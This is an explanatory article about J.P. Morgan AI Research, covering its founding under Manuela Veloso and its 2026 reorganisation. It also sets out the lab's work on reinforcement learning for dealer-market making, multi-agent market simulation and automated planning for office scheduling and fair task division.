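# J.P. Morgan AI Research on reinforcement learning, planning and multi-agent systems

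## What is the laboratory, and what did Manuela Veloso bring to it from robotics?

J.P. Morgan AI Research is the in-house artificial intelligence laboratory of JPMorgan Chase, the largest bank in the United States. The bank set it up in 2018 under Manuela Veloso, a computer scientist from Carnegie Mellon University who had spent much of her career on robots. Its researchers publish academic papers and work with the bank's businesses. Their subjects range from cryptography to financial crime, and three of them concern programs that choose actions. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward over time. In a multi-agent system, several decision-makers act at once and affect each other's results. In automated planning, a program computes a sequence of actions that leads from a described starting state to a goal.

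The bank does not necessarily trade with the agents described in the laboratory's published papers. The trading desks also build their own systems, such as LOXM, a program for executing share orders that dates from 2017, a year before the laboratory existed.

### Why the bank wanted its own research

The bank's stated reason was a gap in the academic literature. Sanoke Viswanathan, then chief administrative officer of its corporate and investment bank, complained in 2018 that "there isn't enough core research going on in areas such as market simulations", as WatersTechnology's *JPMorgan to Invest in AI, Tackle Privacy Concerns* reported. The other area he mentioned was the prediction of time series such as prices. A bank would care about simulation in particular because a dealer cannot rerun yesterday's market to find out what its clients and competitors would have done at a different price.

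At the time, Veloso headed Carnegie Mellon's machine learning department. She was to start in July and report to Viswanathan, according to American Banker's *JPMorgan recruits top academic for AI efforts*. The bank also hired another roboticist that year, Tucker Balch, who had taught AI and robotics at Carnegie Mellon and Georgia Tech. He joined as a managing director and led teams on multi-agent simulation and high-frequency electronic markets, according to JPMorgan.

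Veloso told Evident, a firm that tracks AI adoption at 50 large banks, that she began as "one person" and spent her first months listening to the business (*Why AI research really matters*, 2026). She went on to hire more than 100 specialists. By 2024 the team had 115 researchers with doctorates or master's degrees, according to ThinkND's *Meet the Speaker*. Evident ranks it as the largest AI research team at any of the 50 banks, and says JPMorgan published nearly 40% of all the banks' AI papers during her tenure. Evident also credits the research with contributing to the bank's biggest AI successes, but does not name them.

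### An agent with shares to sell

Robots and trading programs can be described in the same formal terms. For example, a program that must sell 1,000 shares for a client within ten minutes is an *agent*. The *state* is everything that affects what happens next: the shares and minutes left, the current price, and the intentions of everyone else in the market. Once a minute, the agent takes an *action*, here the number of shares to sell, and receives a *reward*, a number that scores the step.

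Suppose the agent has 1,000 shares to sell, priced at $20 each. Every 100 shares it sells within a minute lower the price of all the shares it sells in that minute by one cent, and the price then recovers. Selling everything at once costs ten cents a share, or $100 in total. Selling 100 shares a minute for ten minutes costs one cent a share, or $10. But if the price also falls by two cents a minute for unrelated reasons, selling gradually loses another $90, and both approaches cost $100.

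A *policy* is the rule an agent uses to choose an action based on what it observes. "Sell 100 shares every minute" is a policy, and so is a neural network that takes in recent prices and outputs a number of shares to sell. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy over many practice runs to raise the expected total reward, $\mathbb{E}[r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_{10}]$, where $r_t$ is the reward in minute $t$.

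This is harder in a market than in most board games for two reasons. The first is *partial observability*: the agent can read the public quotes, but it cannot see the order that a pension fund intends to place in five minutes. The second is that a market is a multi-agent system. If competing programs detect that the agent sells 100 shares at the start of every minute, they can lower their bids just beforehand. The same policy then earns less, so the agent's estimate of its value is out of date. When all the participants learn at once, the best policy for each keeps changing as the others adapt.

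Unlike reinforcement learning, which starts from trial runs, planning starts from a description of the world. The planner needs a list of facts, a goal, and a set of possible actions, each with its requirements and effects. If a client wants euros in a Madrid account by Friday, the planner has to find a sequence of actions: sell the shares, wait for the dollars to arrive, convert them, and transfer the euros. Each step meets a requirement of the next. Finding such a sequence is hard because the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length.

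### From Carnegie Mellon to the bank

Veloso's early work addressed that search problem. Carnegie Mellon researchers had been developing a planning system called PRODIGY since the 1980s. In *Planning and Learning by Analogical Reasoning* (1994), which grew out of her doctoral thesis, Veloso gave it a memory of past solutions. The program stored each plan together with the reasons for its choices, such as which goal a step served and which alternatives had failed. Given a new problem, it retrieved a similar old one and went through the old decisions in order, checking whether each reason still held. If so, it kept the step without searching; otherwise, it returned to ordinary planning for that part. In the earlier example, a client who wants yen in Tokyo needs the same chain with a different currency and account, and the stored reasons show which steps depend on those details, which a bare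 list of steps would not.

Daniel Borrajo, who later joined Veloso at the bank, co-wrote *Integrating Planning and Learning*, a 1995 overview of PRODIGY. So the laboratory's planning research grew out of work at Carnegie Mellon and involves some of the same people.

Veloso's work on robot soccer also had to deal with opponents, teammates and time limits. According to JPMorgan, she co-founded the RoboCup Federation, which organises international robot soccer competitions, and is a past president. *Task Decomposition, Dynamic Role Assignment, and Low-Bandwidth Communication for Real-Time Strategic Teamwork* (1999), by Peter Stone and Veloso, describes one way for a team to coordinate without a central controller. Before the match, the players agree on formations, roles and the cues for changing them, such as the score and the time left. Stone and Veloso called this a locker-room agreement.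 During play, each robot or simulated player acts on its own partial view of the field and changes role or formation on the agreed cues, so the team needs very few messages.

The part of this earlier work closest to markets is a learning rule from Michael Bowling and Veloso's *Multiagent Learning Using a Variable Learning Rate* (2002), which addresses the moving target problem. In the game of matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails; one wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ. An equilibrium is a pair of policies from which neither player gains by departing alone, and the only one in this game is for both to play heads half the time. But if both players keep shifting a little towards whichever side is winning more often at the moment, their policies circle the equilibrium without reaching it. One leans towards heads, the other responds with tails, the first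 follows, and the cycle repeats.

Bowling and Veloso's remedy was to have the agent learn slowly when winning, at a small rate $\delta_w$, and quickly when losing, at a larger rate $\delta_l$. The agent is winning if its current policy earns more against the opponent's present behaviour than its equilibrium policy would. Since an agent usually does not know the equilibrium, the practical version of the rule uses the average of the agent's past policies instead. The intuition is that a winning player should expect the opponent to change soon, and should not commit itself further.

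In matching pennies, the rule turns the circle into an inward spiral. For very small steps, each full loop multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by $(\delta_w/\delta_l)^2$, so if the losing rate is twice the winning rate, a quarter of the distance remains after one loop. Bowling and Veloso proved convergence for games with two players and two actions each, assuming that both players follow the rule and that the steps are infinitely small. For larger games, including rock-paper-scissors and a simplified soccer on a grid, they had only experiments. The theorem does not come close to covering a market with dozens of dealers, each choosing among many prices on partial information. The diagnosis still applies there, because learners who are individually sensible can keep reacting to each other without ever settling.

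The last idea is symbiotic autonomy, Veloso's name for designing a robot to recognize its limits and ask people for help when it reaches them. *An Effective Personal Mobile Robot Agent Through Symbiotic Human-Robot Interaction* (2010), by Stephanie Rosenthal, Joydeep Biswas and Veloso, describes CoBot, a robot that escorted visitors around a university building. CoBot could plan a route and supply information about the visit, but it had no arms to open doors and sometimes lost track of where it was. It asked visitors for help with both problems, since they could open doors and read door labels even though they did not know the building.

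That principle works only if the robot can reliably estimate its own uncertainty, because a robot that is wrong about its position but confident in it will never ask for help. The nearest equivalent in trading would be a program that hands an order back to a human trader when the market no longer resembles the conditions it was trained on, and it too would need a reliable estimate of its uncertainty.

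### The agenda and the people

On its agenda page, JPMorgan's *Artificial Intelligence Research*, the bank divides the laboratory's work into seven foundational areas:

- Data and Knowledge
- Learning from Experience, which includes reinforcement learning
- Reasoning and Planning
- Safe Human-AI Interaction
- Multi-Agent Systems, which includes simulation, negotiation and game theory
- Secure and Private AI
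- Machine Vision and Language

Evident's interview with Veloso gives "Recourse, Optimization, and Planning" in place of the third area. "Recourse" is probably a slip for "Reasoning", and the agenda page lists optimization as a topic within Reasoning and Planning, so the two names most likely refer to the same area. Under Safe Human-AI Interaction the bank also lists "Agent Symbiosis", which recalls the CoBot work.

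The laboratory has seven long-term goals alongside its research areas. The bank wants AI to predict and affect economic systems, eradicate financial crime, "liberate" data so that institutions can share it without leaking sensitive information, perfect the experience of clients, make employees more productive, and continuously monitor all processes for compliance with laws and regulations. It also wants the AI it builds to be ethical and socially beneficial. None of these goals is to trade on the bank's behalf. The closest is the goal for economic systems, which involves understanding them and finding strategies for extreme or unseen situations.

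Sumitra Ganesh has led the group for multi-agent learning and simulation. Her Berkeley doctorate was about inferring the goal behind a person's movements from 3D images, and she worked at Goldman Sachs before joining JPMorgan in 2016. Her team built a simulation platform in which reinforcement learning produces the behaviour of the simulated participants. JPMorgan says it applies the platform to markets, operational processes and consumer loans to analyse what would happen under different conditions and to improve strategies. This describes a tool used within the bank to study decisions, rather than a program that makes them. Nelson Vadori works on the mathematics of many agents learning together, including the laboratory's experiments with dealer markets, where investors trade directly with dealers.

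On the planning side, Borrajo is a research director at the bank and a professor at Universidad Carlos III in Madrid, according to a research meeting's *Speakers* page. Alberto Pozanco works with him on planning and its uses in finance. Mahmoud Mahfouz studies autonomous agents for markets they can only partly observe, including how to schedule and carry out trades. Before joining the laboratory, he wrote software for the bank's traders. Before that, according to his website, he interned as a robotics engineer at a British fusion laboratory.

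### The changes of 2026

Veloso announced on LinkedIn on February 19, 2026 that she was stepping down, according to Risk.net's *JP Morgan AI research founder and head departs*. Ganesh has reportedly succeeded her. Risk.net's later column *People* reports that the bank declined to comment on the departure. The column presents it as related to a reorganisation of the bank's data and AI leadership, but nobody has published evidence that one caused the other.

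The reorganisation was under way a week earlier. The bank made Guy Halamish chief operating officer of its commercial and investment bank and told him to appoint a chief data and analytics officer for each of its main businesses, according to Bloomberg Law's *JPMorgan Promotes Halamish With Mandate to Accelerate AI Rollout* (2026). These officers answer jointly to Halamish and to the head of the business. Mousavizadeh and Ayles (2026) wrote in *AI remakes the org chart* that the research division itself "will shift into the lines of business" and that the bank was giving less priority to open-ended work. It is hard to tell how far this has gone, because *People*, published after their newsletter, still described the group as a central hub for the bank's long-term development of AI.

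The executive who oversees the laboratory has also changed. Banking Dive reported that an earlier reorganisation put AI Research under Teresa Heitsenrether, the chief data and analytics officer. She sat on the bank's operating committee. In July 2026 Scot Baldry, the chief technology officer, took over her title and mandate, but he is not on the committee and reports to the chief information officer, according to Advisor Perspectives' *JPMorgan AI Chief, Longtime Trader Exits After Four Decades* (2026).

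Derek Waldron, the bank's chief analytics officer, made the case for the shift in a podcast that Mousavizadeh and Ayles quote. He argued that the bank will sooner or later have access to a very powerful model, which will create no value unless the bank can connect it to its own systems, data and processes. Veloso later argued for open-ended enquiry in *Manuela Veloso on how banks can make their AI dreams reality*, a Risk.net profile of September 2026. She compared AI to electricity, whose present uses nobody could have conceived at the start. She and Waldron disagree about whether a bank can tell in advance which uses will matter.

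In markets, at least, the bank wants to develop its own models. A job advertisement, JPMorgan's *Quantitative Trading & Research*, describes an AI Market Lab inside the group that runs systematic trading in currencies, interest rates, commodities, credit and shares. Recruits would train transformers, the type of neural network used in today's language models, from scratch on order and transaction data, then adapt them for pricing, market making, trade execution and risk management. Tests would include simulated trading and "live markouts", which measure how prices move after real trades. The advertisement is evidence of what the bank wants to build, but it does not establish that any such model is already used to set prices or place orders. It places the work in the trading division, outside the laboratory that Veloso founded.

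## How do learning agents behave when they compete to trade?

Much of the laboratory's research on competing traders concerns dealer markets, also called over-the-counter markets. The dealers, or *market makers*, continuously quote a price at which they will buy and another at which they will sell. Most currency trading works this way. A market maker sees only the trades it wins, so it has to infer its competitors' prices from those trades.

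### One learner against one rival

In *Reinforcement Learning for Market Making in a Multi-agent Dealer Market*, Ganesh, Vadori and colleagues (2019) trained a single market maker by reinforcement learning. Their simulated market has one security, 20 investors and an exchange that publishes reference prices. In each 15-minute step, every investor buys or sells one unit with equal probability and trades with whichever market maker offers the better price.

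The exchange's *mid-price* is halfway between its best buying and selling prices. Here, *spread* means the distance from the mid-price to the price of a trade. A market maker quotes a spread of $(1+e)$ times the exchange's, so it matches the exchange at $e = 0$ and undercuts the exchange's spread by a quarter at $e = -0.25$.

The agent observes its trades in the previous step, its market share, the exchange's prices, its *inventory* (what it holds or owes after its trades so far), and how much that inventory last gained or lost. It then chooses a value of $e$ for its buying price, another for its selling price, and the fraction of its inventory to *hedge*, or trade away on the exchange. Its reward is the spread it earns from investors, minus the cost of hedging, plus any gain or minus any loss in the value of its inventory.

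Suppose the mid-price is $100, the exchange's spread is two cents, and the agent holds four units. To reduce its inventory, the agent sets an attractive selling price of $100.015 ($e = -0.25$) and leaves its buying price at $99.98. Setting the two prices unevenly to attract offsetting trades is called *skewing*. The agent also hedges two of its four units, which costs two cents each. Investors then buy six units from it and sell it two, which earns 6 × 1.5 + 2 × 2 = 13 cents. The agent now owes two units. If the mid-price falls by a cent, the agent gains two cents on them, and its reward for the step is 13 − 4 + 2 = 11 cents.

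Ganesh and colleagues trained the agent against each of several rivals, from five random starting points, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that keeps each policy update small. Some rivals always quoted the same $e$, and others drew it at random. The most realistic rival was an adaptive market maker that recorded how investors had responded to its past quotes. It set its prices to reach a target market share, then skewed them to reduce its inventory, with a larger skew the more risk-averse it was. The table shows the agent's lead in average profit per step, multiplied by 100.

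| Rival | Learner's lead |
|---|---|
| Always quotes $e = -0.5$ | 29.3 |
| Always quotes $e = 0$ | 76.2 |
| Draws $e$ between −0.5 and 0.5 | 59.7 |
| Draws $e$ between −1 and 1 | 54.1 |
| Adaptive, 25% target, risk aversion 0 | 81.2 |
| Adaptive, 25% target, risk aversion 1 | 94.1 |
| Adaptive, 25% target, risk aversion 2 | 92.5 |
| Adaptive, 50% target, risk aversion 0 | −4.4 |
| Adaptive, 50% target, risk aversion 1 | 5.6 |
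| Adaptive, 50% target, risk aversion 2 | 26.4 |

The learner's large leads over the adaptive rival come partly from differences in their goals. A rival that targets only a quarter of the market leaves most of the trades to the learner. A risk-averse rival gives up profit to reduce its inventory, while the learner's reward counts only profit. The learner has no lead in the fairest comparison, against the rival that targets half the market and ignores risk. It earned 7.9 less than that rival from spreads and made up only part of the difference on its inventory.

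### Did it learn the rival's prices?

To find out what the agent had learned, Ganesh and colleagues worked out the best quote against a single rival whose habits are known. If $F(e)$ is the probability that the rival quotes $e$ or less, and ties are negligible, the expected profit per trade on offer, in units of the exchange's spread, is

$$(1+e)\,(1-F(e)).$$

The first factor is the profit on a trade the agent wins, and the second is the chance that the agent wins it. The formula assumes that the investors' trades do not depend on the rival's quotes. If the rival draws $e$ uniformly between −0.5 and 0.5, the agent's best choice of $e$ is −0.25. The agent then wins 75% of the trades at 0.75 of the exchange's spread and earns 0.5625 per trade on offer. If it matched the exchange at $e = 0$, it would win half the trades and earn 0.5.

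The trained agent quoted −0.20 on average against this rival. A steady quote of −0.20 would earn 0.56, so the difference hardly matters. Against the rival that draws its quotes between −1 and 1, where the best choice is 0, the agent averaged −0.03. In both cases, the agent saw only its own prices and the trades they brought, not the rival's quotes.

Against the rival that always quotes 0, the agent apparently learned to leave a margin for the variation in its own quotes. The best reply is to undercut by the smallest possible amount, so the agent's average of −0.22 seems a worse result, giving away about a fifth of the spread. It probably quoted this low because its quotes had a standard deviation of about 0.15 and every quote above 0 loses all the trades. If the variation follows a normal distribution, the most profitable average is itself about −0.22.

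The agent also learned skewing, which the researchers had built into the adaptive rival but not into the learner. When they made the mid-price drift strongly upwards, the agent bought as much as it could as early as it could, and when the price drifted strongly downwards, it owed about 16 units on average. Dealers would recognise both skewing and trading on the drift, but trading on the drift is a bet on the market's direction, which a bank may not want its market maker to make.

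### Penalties for risk

An agent that is rewarded only for profit is indifferent to how widely its gains and losses swing. Ganesh and colleagues tried subtracting one of three penalties from the reward:

- 0.4 times the standard deviation of the inventory's gains and losses over the last ten steps
- 0.07 times the square of the latest gain or loss
- 0.3 times the latest loss, with no penalty for a gain

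All three made the agent hold less inventory and reduced the swings in its value. The researchers found the weights by trial and error, because a very large penalty led the agent to quote such a wide spread that it stopped trading. Suppose trading earns 2 per step and the penalty measures its risk as 5. With a weight of 0.3, the reward is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. With a weight of 0.5, it is −0.5, so an agent that wins no trades does better, with a reward of zero. In that case the agent stops trading because of how the reward is set, not because the learning algorithm has failed.

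A second paper looked at what such penalties measure. Vadori, Ganesh and colleagues (2020), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out that the usual measure of risk, the variance of the total reward, includes changes that the agent can see coming. The interest on an overnight deposit varies from day to day, for example, but the depositor knows the rate beforehand. Their method penalises only the surprise. It replaces each reward $R_{t+1}$ with

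$$R_{t+1} - \frac{\beta}{2}\left(R_{t+1} - \bar{R}(s_t,a_t)\right)^2,$$

where $\bar{R}(s_t,a_t)$ is the average reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, which the agent estimates as it learns, and $\beta$ sets its aversion to risk. The running total of the surprises is a *martingale*, a process whose next change is always zero on average.

The paper gives a small example of the problem with penalising ordinary variance. An agent faces one of two states at random, knows which, and chooses between two actions. The rewards for the two actions are 2 and 4 in the first state, and 10 and 8 in the second. The sensible policy is to take 4 in the first state and 10 in the second, for an average of 7 and a variance of 9. Always taking the second action gives 4 or 8, for an average of 6 and a variance of 4. With a strong enough penalty on variance, the agent therefore always takes the second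 action and gives up an average of one point of reward per step, even though there is no uncertainty when it chooses. With the new penalty it picks the sensible policy however large $\beta$ is, because there are no surprises to penalise.

Vadori and colleagues then let an agent divide its money between a risky asset and a risk-free one whose return varied but was known in advance. As they raised the ordinary variance penalty, the agent stopped investing in either. Under the new penalty, it moved its money into the risk-free asset.

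They suggested market making as an application but did not test it. The method would probably solve only part of the problem there. When the mid-price has no drift, any gain or loss on inventory is unexpected, so a large enough $\beta$ would still teach a market maker not to trade.

### One policy for many agents

In the 2019 experiments, only one agent trained a neural network. Training a separate network for each of many dealers would be slow, and two dealers with nearly the same aims might end up behaving quite differently. *Calibration of Shared Equilibria in General Sum Partially Observable Markov Games* (Vadori, Ganesh and colleagues, 2020) uses a single network for all the dealers. The network takes each agent's observations and its *type*, which describes, for instance, how averse it is to holding inventory and which customers it can reach. Because these inputs differ, the agents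 act differently even though they share a policy.

It is not obvious what such training leads to, since an update that helps one agent may hurt another. Vadori and colleagues proved that, on average, each update amounts to picking an agent at random and improving its reward while all the others keep the current policy. They compare the situation to submitting a chess program before a coin toss decides who plays white. A *shared equilibrium* is a policy $\pi^*$ that cannot be improved in this way:

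$$\hat{V}(\pi,\pi^*) \le \hat{V}(\pi^*,\pi^*) \quad \text{for every policy } \pi,$$

where $\hat{V}(\pi,\pi^*)$ is the expected reward of a randomly chosen agent that uses $\pi$ while everyone else uses $\pi^*$.

Their proof that training converges assumes that some bounded score of skill rises by at least a fixed amount whenever a new policy clearly beats the old one. If the score runs from 0 to 1 and each improvement adds at least 0.01, there can be no more than 100 improvements. Rock-paper-scissors breaks the assumption because paper improves on rock, scissors on paper and rock on scissors, so the score would have to rise forever. Bowling and Veloso's learning rule was meant to damp this circling. Nobody has shown that a realistic dealer market satisfies the assumption, and in their experiments the researchers relied on seeing the rewards settle down.

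A simulation that has settled may still look nothing like the market the bank wants to study. The same paper adds a second learner, a *calibrator*, that adjusts the mix of agent types until the results match chosen targets, such as one merchant's share of the market. The calibrator learns alongside the agents, which avoids having to retrain them all for every mix. It learns in small steps and more slowly than they do, so that they have time to adapt.

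The test market had 500 customers and five or ten merchants, with 20 to 23 adjustable parameters and between 2 and 20 targets. The calibrator came closer to the targets than Bayesian optimisation, a standard method that chooses each trial by fitting a statistical model to past ones. It also approached them more smoothly, while Bayesian optimisation made large jumps. In one experiment, Bayesian optimisation left a merchant with a negative reward, although any merchant can earn zero by not trading.

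Hitting the targets is limited evidence that the simulation is realistic. Two of the experiments adjusted 23 parameters to match two market shares, and many combinations of parameters could presumably do that. Those combinations might produce the same current shares but different predictions of what happens when a dealer raises its prices, which is the kind of question the simulation is meant to answer.

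### A simulated currency market

*Towards Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning driven Over-The-Counter Market Simulations* (Vadori, Ardon and colleagues, 2022) is the fullest version of this work. The clients learn as well, with the dealers sharing one network and the clients another. Some clients trade only for profit, while others must trade a certain quantity whatever the price, like a company that has to pay a supplier in euros. The dealers' reward combines market share with profit minus a risk penalty. Real dealers pursue market share, but earlier models mostly left it out.

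In the main experiment three dealers served 12 clients that had to trade and two that traded for profit. The researchers varied the first dealer's characteristics at random during training, so that the network learned a whole range of behaviour, and then changed one characteristic at a time:

- With access to more of the clients that had to trade, the dealer skewed its prices more, hedged less and quoted more competitively. A steady flow of clients gives it a cheaper way to reduce its inventory than the exchange.
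- With access to more profit-seeking clients, it quoted less competitively and hedged more, and both its profit and its market share fell.
- When it was more averse to risk, it skewed and hedged more, held less inventory and earned less.
- When it put more weight on profit, it charged more, held its inventory for longer and lost market share.

The researchers did not program in these sensible reactions. The reactions are also consistent with textbook theory, which is reassuring about the method but means dealers would learn little about markets from the experiment.

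Vadori and colleagues measured how far two agents' learning works against each other, on a scale from 0 to 1. With one dealer and one profit-seeking client, the figure was about 0.6. When they added a second, identical dealer, the figure between dealer and client fell to 0.2, while the figure between the two dealers was 0.6. They concluded that competition between dealers benefits the customer. That is plausible, but the scale measures conflict in learning rather than the prices clients pay. Jafree, Jain and Firoozye (2025), in *When AI Trading Agents Compete*, cite contrary evidence from a 2022 study by Colliard, Foucault and Lovo, in which learning market makers came to quote prices above the competitive level.

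The 2022 paper thanks the bank's automated currency-trading team for "the impetus and motivation" behind the work. The traders were evidently interested, but this does not show that they use the simulator.

### Withstanding false messages

In the markets above, agents affect each other only through prices and trades. In other multi-agent systems, agents exchange messages, and an attacker can mislead an agent by altering some of the messages it receives. *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2022), a collaboration between the University of Maryland and the laboratory, presents a defence with a mathematical guarantee.

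During training, the agent learns to act on a small random subset of its messages. After training, it computes an action for every possible subset of that size and takes the most common action, or the median if the action is a quantity. Suppose it receives ten messages, two of them false, and considers them in pairs. Of the 45 possible pairs, 28 contain only honest messages. Because these are a majority, the median must lie within the range of actions computed from them, whatever the false messages contain.

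If four of the ten messages are false, only 15 of the 45 pairs are honest and this argument fails. The agent would have to consider messages one at a time, since six of the ten are still honest. The agent therefore gives up information to protect itself against more false messages, and it has no protection once half of the messages are false. The defence also does not help if the honest senders all make the same mistake.

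Sun and colleagues report that the method clearly improved the agents' rewards under attack in several test environments. Their examples involve drones and hacked devices rather than trading. The assumption of an honest majority would be harder to justify in a market, where a single trader can place any number of misleading orders.

### How realistic are the simulated clients?

The main objection to all the trading experiments is that an agent learns only about the counterparties it meets. The investors in the 2019 market buy and sell at random, and the price moves independently of what they do. Real clients sometimes know more than the dealer, which then suffers from *adverse selection*, buying just before the price falls and selling just before it rises. Suppose a dealer earns one cent on each trade, but a quarter of its clients trade just before the price moves five cents against it. It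 then loses a quarter of a cent per trade on average, while a simulation without such clients would show a profit.

Ganesh and colleagues were aware of this and named informed investors as a subject for future work. They did run one test with investors who knew every future price move. The learner hedged much more than the adaptive rival and beat it. But hedging was free, which removed the main difficulty, and the rival could not detect that its clients were well informed.

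In *Cooperative Multi-Agent Market Making on Prediction-Market Order Books*, a master's thesis at the London School of Economics, Lejmi (2026) argues that learning with synthetic counterparties is limited by how well they imitate real orders, and that market makers trained on recorded orders often learn to stop quoting. Too large a risk penalty has a similar effect, but here not quoting may be the right choice, if every available quote loses money. Lejmi trained agents on data from 417 markets on Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. The redesigned agents quoted more often and lost less than the standard version, but none showed a reliable profit on markets held back for testing. Each design was trained only once, so even the comparison between them is uncertain.

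A better simulation is one possible response. Jafree and colleagues at University College London used a model in which each order makes further orders more likely, so that trading moves the price. Jain also works in JPMorgan's Quantitative Research group, which is separate from the laboratory. The researchers set a learning market maker against a trader executing a large order in equal pieces. After training, the market maker learned to profit from the price movement the order caused, though this did not necessarily make the order much more expensive to execute.

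Two details limit how far this applies to real markets. During training, the researchers told the market maker whether a large order was under way and in which direction, which a real dealer would have to guess. Before they introduced the large order, the market maker had an average Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to risk, of 129. Investors generally consider a ratio of 3 excellent. High-frequency traders can exceed that, but a ratio of 129 suggests that the simulated market was far too easy.

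For *JaxMARL-HFT*, Mohl, Frey and colleagues (2025) instead used real orders. They built a simulator at Oxford that replays them, and trained a market maker and an order-execution agent together on a year's worth, about 400 million. They borrowed a reward design and simplified versions of pricing actions from the laboratory's papers. The agents beat standard benchmarks, but only with carefully designed actions and rewards. Mohl and colleagues also give a reason to continue with the laboratory's approach. Simulations with hand-written traders have so many parameters that they are hard to calibrate and check, and agents that learn their own behaviour need fewer.

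Replayed real orders are realistic, but the people who placed them cannot react to the new agent's prices. Simulated traders can react, which is the reason for simulating a market, but their orders are less realistic.

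## What does the laboratory use automated planning for?

A planner such as Veloso's PRODIGY works from a description of the situation and, unlike the simulated dealers, needs no practice. The laboratory has used planning and closely related optimisation methods to schedule office work, divide jobs among agents, simulate a bank's customers and look for flaws in procedures, none of which involves deciding what to trade.

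### Finding Edith a desk

Suppose Edith wants to work in the office on Thursday, but five colleagues already have the five desks. One desk is free on Friday. The planner starts from a list of facts, such as "Fei has a desk on Thursday" and "Friday has a free desk". The goal is one more fact, "Edith has a desk on Thursday". Three kinds of action are available:

| Action | Requires | Effect | Cost |
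|---|---|---|---|
| Move a colleague to another day | A free desk on the new day | Frees a desk on the old day and fills one on the new day | 2 |
| Rent an extra desk | Nothing | Adds a free desk on that day | 5 |
| Give Edith a desk | A free desk on that day | Edith has the desk, which is no longer free | 1 |

The planner cannot give Edith a desk on Thursday because none are free. It can first move Fei to Friday, for a total cost of 3, or rent a desk, for a total cost of 6. A planner that minimizes total cost moves Fei.

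Formally, an action $a$ deletes some facts from the state $s$ and adds others, so the new state is

$$(s \setminus \mathrm{DEL}(a)) \cup \mathrm{ADD}(a).$$

This notation follows *Counterfactual Reasoning in Automated Planning* (Pozanco, Borrajo and Veloso, 2026), a survey that Veloso worked on before she left the bank. A plan is a sequence of actions, and it is valid if each action's requirements are met when the action is taken and the final state contains the goal.

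But perhaps Fei has to be in on Thursday to work with colleagues. The description left that out, so the plan fits the description but would not work in practice. If the planner may not move people on days when they are needed, and all five are needed on Thursday, the cheapest plan is to rent a desk.

A reinforcement learner would instead need a simulated office to practise in and a reward for seating Edith, minus the costs. Nobody would have to list the requirements of each action, although the simulator would have to enforce them. Once trained, the learner could respond immediately, but a new kind of goal would usually require more training. A planner accepts a new goal without training but has to search again each time. In its basic form, it also assumes that every action works exactly as described.

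A standard planner has a fixed goal, so it cannot ask Edith whether Friday would do, as a human assistant probably would. Pozanco and colleagues reviewed methods that change the goal, the starting facts or the actions, and found very few systems that change more than one of these.

### Telling Edith why

When pandemic restrictions limited the number of desks, the bank had to allocate them among employees. Allocating desks over a week is scheduling rather than planning, because the order of the steps does not matter. *Explaining Preference-driven Schedules* (Pozanco, Mosca et al., 2022) presents EXPRES, a method for telling employees why a schedule did not give them what they wanted.

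The bank ranked employees' preferences in four classes: a minimum number of office days, then important meetings, then days with a working group, and finally favourite weekdays, such as Edith's Thursday. The scheduler satisfies as many preferences as it can in the first class, then as many as it can in the second without lowering the first total, and so on.

For each of the five people who got a Thursday desk, EXPRES finds a satisfied preference, at least as important as Edith's, that explains why. In the paper's example, Bob wants to come in all five days. George and Charlie each want at least four and are away for one, so neither can give up Thursday. Alice has a meeting, and Fei is there with a working group. When several reasons would work, EXPRES picks the set with the smallest total rank, here 1 + 1 + 1 + 2 + 3 = 8. Edith would read, without names, that three people needed the day to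 reach their minimum, one had a meeting and one had to be with a group. EXPRES could instead cite Alice's working group, for a total of 9, which would be useful if her meeting were confidential.

That answers only part of her question. The explanation does not show whether another schedule could have satisfied just as many preferences in every class while giving Edith her Thursday and disappointing someone else.

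In simulations with 50 employees, EXPRES found its best explanation in under half a second on average. It did worse when the unmet preference was for a minimum number of days. With ten employees, it found no explanation in about 35% of those cases, because only other employees' satisfied minimums could serve as reasons and there were too few.

Pozanco and colleagues also ran two studies with the bank's staff. In the first, ten managers and assistants who had made schedules with the bank's tool wrote explanations for two fictitious employees. They took over three minutes on average for each explanation, while EXPRES took less than a second. None of their explanations gave a valid reason for every desk. In the second study, 28 employees each chose the three most satisfying of six explanations, three written by people and three by EXPRES. They chose EXPRES's explanations 55 times and the human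 ones 29 times in one scenario, and 51 and 33 times in the other.

This is decent evidence that staff like specific reasons, although the most popular human explanation, that too many people had asked for Thursday, was also the vaguest. The participants were judging someone else's disappointment, and the researchers had picked the human explanations for variety rather than quality. They left it to later work to test whether an explanation makes people happier with their own schedule.

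The paper describes the scheduling tool, but not EXPRES itself, as deployed at the bank. The tool is the only system discussed here whose paper reports everyday use.

### Dividing the work fairly

In *Fairness in Multi-Agent Planning*, Pozanco and Borrajo (2022) seek fair schedules partly to prevent burnout and partly because an employer might then have less to explain. In their example, three robots have eight jobs to do in a warehouse. The plan that uses the least energy gives all eight jobs to one robot, while the fastest plan uses two robots and leaves the third idle.

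Their first definition of fairness, *maximin*, looks at whoever achieves the fewest goals and makes that number as large as possible:

$$\max\left(\min_i |g_i|\right),$$

where $|g_i|$ is the number of goals that agent $i$ achieves. Their second, *proportional equality*, minimises the gap between the agents with the most and the fewest goals. Giving the robots four, two and two jobs is fair by the first definition, since with eight jobs the minimum cannot exceed two. Only a split of three, three and two is fair by the second. Each definition also has a version that counts the cost of an agent's actions instead of its goals. Taken alone, those versions would reward a robot for driving in circles, so the researchers made cost a secondary objective.

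The laboratory tried two methods for dividing goals fairly among robots. The first assigns the goals fairly and then plans, which can fail if the assignment is impossible. For example, if three robots are each given a job that needs a hammer and there are only two hammers, no plan exists. The second lets the planner choose the assignment and adds a large penalty for unfairness. This avoids impossible assignments but makes the search harder, and it works only for definitions of fairness that count goals.

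On 180 standard problems, an ordinary planner called LAMA tended to give all the work to one or two agents. Assigning goals in advance produced plans about 1.2 times worse in cost than LAMA's and about 2.2 times better in fairness. This method solved 170 to 174 of the problems, depending on the definition, while the penalty method solved 141 or 142. Fairness therefore added fairly little to plan cost in these tests, at least when the agents were interchangeable enough for a fair division to exist.

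### Simulated customers with something to hide

A planner can also generate behaviour for someone else to interpret. In *Simulating and Classifying Behavior in Adversarial Environments Based on Action-State Traces*, Borrajo, Veloso and Shah (2020) used one to study how to detect money laundering. Existing datasets mostly contained only transactions, but the researchers also wanted the connections between people, companies and accounts.

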